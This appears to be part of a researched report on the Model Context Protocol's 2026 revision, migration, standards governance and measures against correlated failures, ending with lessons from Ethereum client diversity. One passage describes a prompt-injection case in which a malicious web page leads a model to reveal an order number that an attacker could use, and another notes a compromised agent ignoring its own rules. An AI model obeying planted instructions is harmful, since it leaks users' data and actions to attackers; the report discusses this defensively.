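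Deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months, and in practice they should last a little longer. A second Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, from November, moved the project to two releases a year, with the next two due on March 30 and September 28, 2027. The twelve months end between those dates, so the September release, fourteen months after the deprecation, is the first scheduled one that could remove anything. The maintainers would also have to approve a separate proposal for each removal.

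The same schedule will slow ordinary repairs. Proposals have to be final about two and a half months before a release, so a safer rule proposed in February 2027 would have to wait until September. Critical security fixes can still go in during the last month before a release, and SDK maintainers can patch their own code at any time.

### How many servers have moved?

The four main SDKs, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, supported the new version on the day it came out. GitHub (2026) had updated its MCP server several days earlier. There seems to be no public count of how many deployed servers have been updated.

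*MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August. The increase shows how quickly people are coming to depend on MCP, but not which version of it the calls used.

The limited evidence suggests that many clients haven't moved to the new version. In *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec*, Tiwari (2026) reported in late November that plenty still used SDKs from 2025, including production agents with fixed versions and desktop apps whose users never update. Tiwari, whose company sells tools for testing MCP, gives no numbers. A server that accepts only the new version returns an error to these clients, and the connection ends.

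Suppose 60% of clients and 60% of servers had moved to the new version, and every program supported only one version. A random client and server could communicate only if both had moved or neither had, which is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. MCP has mostly avoided this split because upgraded programs can keep supporting the old version. The new TypeScript SDK serves old clients by default, and clients built with the new SDKs fall back to the old introduction if a server needs it. If every upgraded program supported both versions, all pairs could connect.

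That support is voluntary. Stacklok's *Enterprise Readiness Guide for the July 2026 MCP Spec Update* points out that the twelve-month promise covers deprecated features but doesn't guarantee that old and new programs will work together. Arcade, which sells tools for agents, warns that supporting several versions takes a lot of work and is hard to sustain.

Package managers both speed up and slow migration to a new version. A developer who installs the Python SDK today gets the new major version, but projects that haven't migrated are advised on PyPI to pin the old one. The old version still receives security patches, according to the MCP Python SDK's *Migration Guide*. Continuing the patches is sensible, since ending them suddenly would leave many agents exposed, but it also means that a project can stay on the old version for a long time without noticing any harm.

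A survey could fill much of this gap. Every server on the new version has to answer a request called `server/discover`, so a researcher could send that request and the old introduction to the same public servers each month and count the replies. The survey would miss private servers and some that require a login. Large hosting companies could cover many of these servers by publishing the share of requests that use each version.

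### An easy test

MCP's quick start on removing sessions is weaker evidence than it seems that the project could fix an unsafe convention, because the change benefited each server's operator immediately. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, GitHub could stop reading from a database on every request. It also didn't have to wait for anyone else to upgrade, because an SDK wrapper kept older clients working.

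Another change in the July version is closer to the problem with email. An agent may use many login services, and a malicious service can sometimes trick it into handing over a login code that an honest one issued. The honest service can prevent this by including its name in a field of the reply called `iss`, which agents must now check if it is present. They don't yet have to reject replies without it, since that would cut them off from every login service that hasn't added the field. The maintainers expect to require rejection in a future version. How soon they can do so without breaking many connections will be a much better test of whether MCP can be repaired.

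MCP has one advantage over email. A handful of SDKs carry most of its traffic, so a few maintainers can make a fix available to nearly every developer on the same day. This shared code could cause many agents to fail at once, but it also makes it easier to fix them all, as long as developers install the update.

### Did the revision pass security work to developers?

*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the July version shifts responsibility for enforcing security from the protocol to developers. The order number in the restaurant's example is only a string in the conversation. If a malicious web page gets the model to reveal it, someone else might use it to change the order. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) reports that other layers now have to handle stored state and repeated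 requests. If a reply gets lost and the agent sends its flour order again, the supplier's program has to recognize the duplicate.

The danger is real, but the old design gave less protection than this implies. A stolen session number could also be used by an attacker, and MCP's guidance was already not to use it to verify who was calling. The supplier's server should check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, as any online shop does. However, the model can now see the number, which gives attackers a new way to get it.

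The specification also keeps some of these duties. If a server pauses to ask the user a question, it can give the client saved state to return with the answer. According to *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), which tests security rules for MCP-style software, the server must protect this state against tampering if it affects permissions or business decisions. If an approval is meant to work only once, the server must enforce that too. The specification only recommends tying the state to a particular user and an expiry time.

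Developers don't always follow even the mandatory rules. Under the 2025 versions, a client had to complete a handshake with the server before doing anything else. mikewang tested a widely available file server by skipping part of the handshake, and then by requesting the tools before the handshake. The server listed all 14 tools both times. So Kale is right that security depends heavily on developers, but it already did before July.

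### Lock-in, disagreement or youth?

Anthropic declined OX Security's request to change the default for starting local programs, but this doesn't look like lock-in. The client and the server it starts are on the same computer, so an SDK could restrict which commands it runs without waiting for any other company to upgrade. Some applications would break, but probably fewer than the removal of sessions affected. Anthropic objected that checking inputs is the developers' job, not that change had become too disruptive. The maintainers could still adopt a safer default if they changed their minds.

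For the rest of the protocol, its youth is the better explanation. The maintainers can remove sessions after 20 months, so existing deployments do not yet prevent them from making major changes. But they wrote, "We don't intend for that to be the norm" about breaking changes, and users will expect them to keep their word. The gaps between versions have grown from three months to eight, and the March release replaces one that the Model Context Protocol roadmap had planned for December 2026.

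The new headers could also make later changes harder. They encourage owners to have their gateways read every request, and a gateway that permits only the operations its owner knew about in 2026 will block one that the maintainers add in 2028. Tiwari warns that requests using the new version will fail at any proxy that strips headers it doesn't recognize. Regular releases should help, because gateways will encounter new values before their owners get used to a fixed set.

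The author estimates an 80% chance that most publicly reachable MCP servers will accept the July 2026 version by the end of 2027, but only a 30% chance that most will refuse the older versions by then. A flaw in the older versions could therefore remain exploitable well after nearly everyone could avoid it. The 30% estimate should rise if ChatGPT, Claude or another large client sets a date to stop connecting to old servers, because server operators would then have the same reason to upgrade that bulk senders had in 2024.

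## What can standards bodies and implementers do to limit common failures?

A standards body can write a safer rule, but it depends on the companies that run clients and servers to implement it. With agent protocols, those companies often employ the engineers who write the specifications.

### Who decides what

| Body | Role in agent protocols | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) | Hosts MCP and A2A | No |
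| IETF | Writes a standard for identifying web bots; may start a group on agent communication | No |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Hosted the early work on WebMCP | No |
| NIST | Publishes guidance on agent identity and security | Only if another agency requires its guidance |
| ISO | Publishes standards for managing AI | Only through laws or contracts that cite them |

The AAIF had 305 members by October 22 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), but eight of them have most of the formal power. Each of these Platinum members pays $350,000 for a guaranteed seat on the governing board, and the tier is full (Agentic AI Foundation, *Members*). Gold members pay $200,000 and share one elected seat. Government agencies and nonprofits can join free but have no vote, and NIST recently joined on those terms. The eight Platinum companies also supply the technical committee, which reviews projects that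 want to join, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) by Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon.

None of these committees approves changes to MCP. Under MCP's governance rules, a group of core maintainers votes on proposals, and either of two lead maintainers can veto the result. The leads also appoint and remove the core maintainers, and nobody else can propose a change to the governance rules. Both leads work at Anthropic. One, Den Delimarsky, took the role in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

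The Model Context Protocol project gives seats to people instead of companies, which it hopes will prevent capture by a single organization. The rule discourages people from voting as their employer's delegate, but a company can still gain a seat by hiring the person who holds it. At least three of the eight people in the core group work at Anthropic. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) shows that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI employ at least one each.

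Neutral hosting therefore only partly protects users. MCP's open license lets anyone copy the specification and develop it separately, so Anthropic can't take back what it has released. If Anthropic's leads vetoed a change that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI all wanted, those companies could make a rival version succeed because they control enough clients. But they would be unlikely to split the protocol over a safer default in an SDK, so the leads probably decide small security questions.

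Engineers at the IETF are still working out how to handle agents. One group is writing Web Bot Auth, and another, AIPREF, is working on how publishers can state preferences about AI's use of their content (Flanagan, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, 2026). In July, 368 people attended a meeting in Vienna about a new group for agent communication (IETF attendance list). In a non-binding show of hands, they favored forming the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38 (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026). While 137 people offered to write or review documents, only 42 offered to implement the protocols, and FIPA also had more people willing to write its standards than to use them.

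The proposal's supporters, who included engineers from Huawei, Alibaba and Cisco, wanted a common way to manage long sessions between agents. One participant at the meeting asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer. Another, Stephen Farrell, worried that nobody had shown how to pass complicated permissions between agents safely, and suggested waiting for a working demonstration. Five days after the meeting, MCP removed its own sessions. The IETF can coordinate with MCP and A2A but has no authority over them.

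The W3C writes standards for web pages and browsers. WebMCP started in one of its community groups, whose reports aren't official W3C standards. ISO's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization manages its AI systems but not the messages agents send.

In February, NIST started an initiative to encourage industry-led agent standards, open-source protocols and security research. Its AI center was supposed to lead this work with other agencies. In September, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "AI" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), and the center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the center has a $10 million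 annual budget and no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research. NIST has continued its guidance on agent identity, with a new post by Booth and colleagues in October.

A government can make a voluntary standard binding by citing it in a law or a purchasing rule. The White House's April 2025 memo on buying AI tells agencies to avoid lock-in, but it doesn't name an agent protocol. The European Commission has asked for standards to support its AI Act on subjects such as record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, none of which requires a particular message format. Leaving specific protocols out seems wise for now. The US rule that agencies buy OSI products didn't lead to OSI's wide adoption, and a rule written around MCP's sessions in 2025 would already be out of date. Governments could more safely require a result, such as logs that an outside auditor can read.

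### Committees or markets?

Companies can agree on a standard in a committee, or one of them can launch a product and hope the others follow. Farrell and Saloner compared the two in *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988).

Suppose two companies have rival drafts. Each company gains 17 if both adopt its own draft, 11 if both adopt the other's, and nothing if they adopt different ones. Each also loses 2.5 for every month without a decision. In a committee, each company decides every month whether to give way, and if both do, they toss a coin. In the market, each decides every month whether to launch its own draft. If only one launches, the other follows, but if both launch in the same month, they are stuck with two standards.

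Neither company can do better by changing its behavior if both give way a third of the time in the committee, or launch half the time in the market. The results are:

| | Committee | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of monthly rounds | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Chance of ending with two standards | 0 | 1 in 3 |
| Average gain for each company | 12 | 8.5 |

Farrell and Saloner's model gives the same ranking. Committees are slower but coordinate more often, and they do better even after allowing for the delay. A mixture, in which companies negotiate but can also launch on their own, can do better than either but isn't guaranteed to. In this example, companies that can launch between meetings give way less often, and the average gain falls slightly, to 11.8.

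Agent protocols have mostly developed through such a mixture. Anthropic launched MCP alone and opened its governance later. The two consent protocols announced on October 6 were close to the model's worst case, since both pairs launched on the same day. But neither protocol had users yet, and the two pairs were working together within a week. A launch is much easier to undo in software than in the model.

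Committees also slow down when more money is at stake. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) studied the IETF between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was becoming commercial and standards were taking longer to finish. Working groups with more commercial participants took longer, but their informational documents, which nobody has to follow, didn't show the same delay. If the IETF had been overloaded, or its subjects had become harder, both kinds of document should have slowed down. Simcoe attributes the delay to companies fighting over who would benefit from the standards.

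Agent protocols now attract the same kind of commercial interest, so their committees will probably slow down too. Some of the extra time would go into finding mistakes, but long review doesn't reliably find them. Many experts reviewed HTTP/2 before its publication in 2015, yet attackers first used its cancellation feature for record-breaking attacks eight years later. Fast releases are reasonable for features that can be removed later, as MCP's maintainers did with message batches. Signatures, permissions and payments deserve slower review, because companies can't easily replace them once others rely on them.

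### Six measures and what they cost

Companies can keep a common interface and still reduce the damage from common failures. The measures below address different ways these failures can happen, but none does much about failures caused by agents sharing a language model.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent implementations before a rule is final | Unclear specification | A second team and some delay |
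| Public conformance tests | Bugs in an implementation | Upkeep, and false confidence |
| Staggered updates | Faulty or poisoned release of shared code | Security fixes arrive later |
| Duplicate registries | Loss of a shared service | Running and checking a second service |
| Limits on what each agent can reach | Attacks and overloads that spread | Some legitimate work gets blocked |
| Joint disclosure of vulnerabilities | Flaw in a specification or in many implementations | Secrecy, which may fail |

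MCP requires an implementation before a change becomes final, but one team can't easily tell that others would read the same sentence differently. Suppose 70% of developers would interpret a rule one way and 30% another. Two independent teams would disagree, and so expose the problem, 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, and three teams would expose it 63% of the time. If only 5% would misread the rule, two teams would expose the problem less than 10% of the time.

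The IETF requires two implementations that work together before it promotes a specification to a full Internet Standard, but most specifications never reach that stage. Two compatible implementations also won't expose a rule that is clear but wrong, such as the one behind KeyTrap. For agent protocols, the two teams should preferably use different language models to help write their code, because a shared model may lead both to misread the specification in the same way.

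Conformance tests take less work, because every SDK can use the same ones. But a gap in the tests can cause a shared failure, since every SDK can pass with the same bug. In UCP Checker's shopping tests, agents often failed to reach checkout even though nearly all the shops conformed. MCP's tests would catch more if they included hostile inputs, such as a private web address or an order with an impossible quantity. The routing failure of 2010 also shows the value of testing products together. Ten implementations make 90 sender-receiver pairs, which is a lot to test by hand but manageable with software.

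Staggered updates can prevent a fault in shared code from hitting everyone at once. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases. But staggering also delays security fixes. If an SDK fix goes to 1% of agents today, another 9% tomorrow and the rest the day after, the average agent waits almost two days, while attackers can study the fix from the first hour. Maintainers should move much faster when attackers are already using the flaw. Staggering also doesn't prevent a leap-day bug from hitting everyone at once if they have all installed the release before February 29.

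Developers can stagger updates themselves by refusing packages less than, say, two days old. That would have kept out the poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which the Python Package Index blocked within hours. The delay works less well if everyone waits, because an early user sometimes has to discover the problem.

### Registries, limits and secrets

A registry that is down 0.1% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. If an agent can use either of two such registries and their outages are independent, it loses both for about half a minute a year. But if a tenth of each registry's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company that hosts both, the agent loses both for about 53 minutes a year. A second registry therefore gives much less protection if it uses the same cloud company as the first.

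Duplicate registries can also make poisoned entries more dangerous. If the agent accepts an address from either registry, an attacker needs to corrupt only one. If it requires both to agree, the attacker has to corrupt both, but an outage at either one stops the agent, which could add up to 17 hours a year. The agent could accept an address from either registry for small purchases and require agreement before sending large payments to a new supplier. Agreement would still be weak evidence if neither registry checked its entries, and OX Security's test suggests that many MCP registries don't.

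Limiting what an agent can reach can help contain attacks that spread through connections. In the earlier example, an attack kept growing when agents had 30 partners each but died out when they had ten. A gateway could have the same effect by letting each agent contact only ten partners a day, as long as owners find and disconnect a compromised agent by the next morning. The limit has to be enforced outside the agent, because a compromised agent can ignore its own rules. A bakery might never notice such a limit, but a wholesaler with 500 customers would need an exception, which would give attackers good reason to target it.

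Suppliers can reduce overloads in a similar way. In the example of the four mills, if the three remaining mills' agents had refused orders above their limit of 30 each, they would have served 90 of the 100 bakeries instead of none. The protocol should therefore include a clear way to refuse an order and say when to try again, and customers' agents need to wait until then instead of repeating the request every second.

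Joint disclosure is the best available response when many independent products have the same flaw, as they did with the HTTP/2 attack and KeyTrap, but somebody has to decide which organizations to tell in advance. If each organization has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten organizations and 39% with 50. A short list reduces that risk, but small implementers left off it learn about the flaw at the same time as attackers. The AAIF's security working group could keep the list for MCP and A2A, and base membership on how many people depend on a product, not on how much its maker pays in dues.

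The best first steps for a company are to stagger updates, limit its agents and use a second registry, because it can do these without anyone else's permission. Shared tests and rules requiring two implementations need the maintainers' cooperation, and joint disclosure requires competitors to trust each other for several weeks.

### What Ethereum's client programs show

Writing two implementations of a specification helps to find mistakes in it, but limits the harm from a bug only if people use both. Ethereum is a good example because several teams write the programs that run its blockchain, and outsiders can estimate how many people use each one.

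People who run the network, called validators, put up a deposit and vote on blocks of transactions. A block becomes *final*, which makes it extremely hard to reverse, once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. Each validator uses one program to process transactions and another to handle votes, and can choose between several of each. The effect of a bug depends on the faulty program's share of the deposits:

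| Share using the faulty program | If the program stops | If it accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Under one third | New blocks still become final | The other validators can finalize the correct chain |
| One third to two thirds | Blocks continue, but none becomes final | The network splits, and neither side is final |
| Over two thirds | Few blocks appear, and none becomes final | The invalid block can become final |

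In January 2024, a bug in Nethermind, a program that processes Ethereum transactions, stopped many of its users' validators from following the chain. Nethermind had about 8% of the network, so blocks kept becoming final and most Ethereum users noticed nothing. Earlier, in May 2023, two of the voting programs, Prysm and Teku, which together ran far more than a third of validators, became overloaded while handling old votes. The network stopped finalizing blocks for about 25 minutes one day and more than an hour the next. Transactions continued, partly because validators using other programs stayed online.

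Prysm failed again in December 2025, when roughly a fifth of validators used it. Voting participation fell to about 75%, which was still enough for finality. The same bug in Lighthouse, which about half of validators used, would have stopped finality.

The biggest worry in January 2024 was that Geth, a competitor to Nethermind, ran 84% of Ethereum validators by some estimates. If Geth had accepted an invalid block, the network could have finalized it. Validators that had voted for the block could not have simply switched sides, because Ethereum takes part of the deposit from anyone who votes for conflicting histories. After the Nethermind bug, campaigners pressed large operators to use other programs, and Geth's share fell to roughly half within about a year. This suggests that a few large operators can change the balance quite quickly.

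Diversity has drawbacks here too. If each program has one serious bug every four years, a network that uses five programs equally has more than one incident a year, each affecting a fifth of validators, while a network with one program has an incident every four years that stops the whole network. Separate programs can also process the same transaction differently, as Geth and its competitor Parity did in November 2016, temporarily splitting the chain. With a single program, the bug would not have caused a split. Ethereum also has to pay or attract several teams, and a major upgrade usually has to wait until they are all ready.

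Agents don't vote on blocks, so a bug in an SDK used by 60% of agents directly affects at most 60% of them. But a threshold can appear when the remaining agents have to do the work of those that failed. Suppose suppliers are the same size and each can fill 20% more orders than it does now. The rest can then cover for the failed suppliers only if no more than a sixth fail, since 5/6 × 1.2 = 1. An SDK used by a tenth of suppliers could fail and all orders would still be filled, but if one used by half failed, 40% of orders would go unfilled.

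Ethereum also penalizes validators more heavily when many of them fail together. A validator that signs conflicting votes pays a small fixed penalty and also loses a fraction of its deposit. That fraction is about three times the share of all deposits penalized within several weeks, so a validator loses about 3% if 1% of deposits are involved and can lose everything if a third are. An operator that uses the most popular program therefore risks more than one that uses a rare program with as many bugs.

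Companies that choose an SDK have no such incentive, because most of the extra harm from failing together falls on others. Insurers could charge more to cover agents that use the most common SDK, but they would need to know how common it is, and download counts are a poor guide. The large hosting companies could publish each SDK's monthly share of requests, which companies could also use to avoid the most common one.
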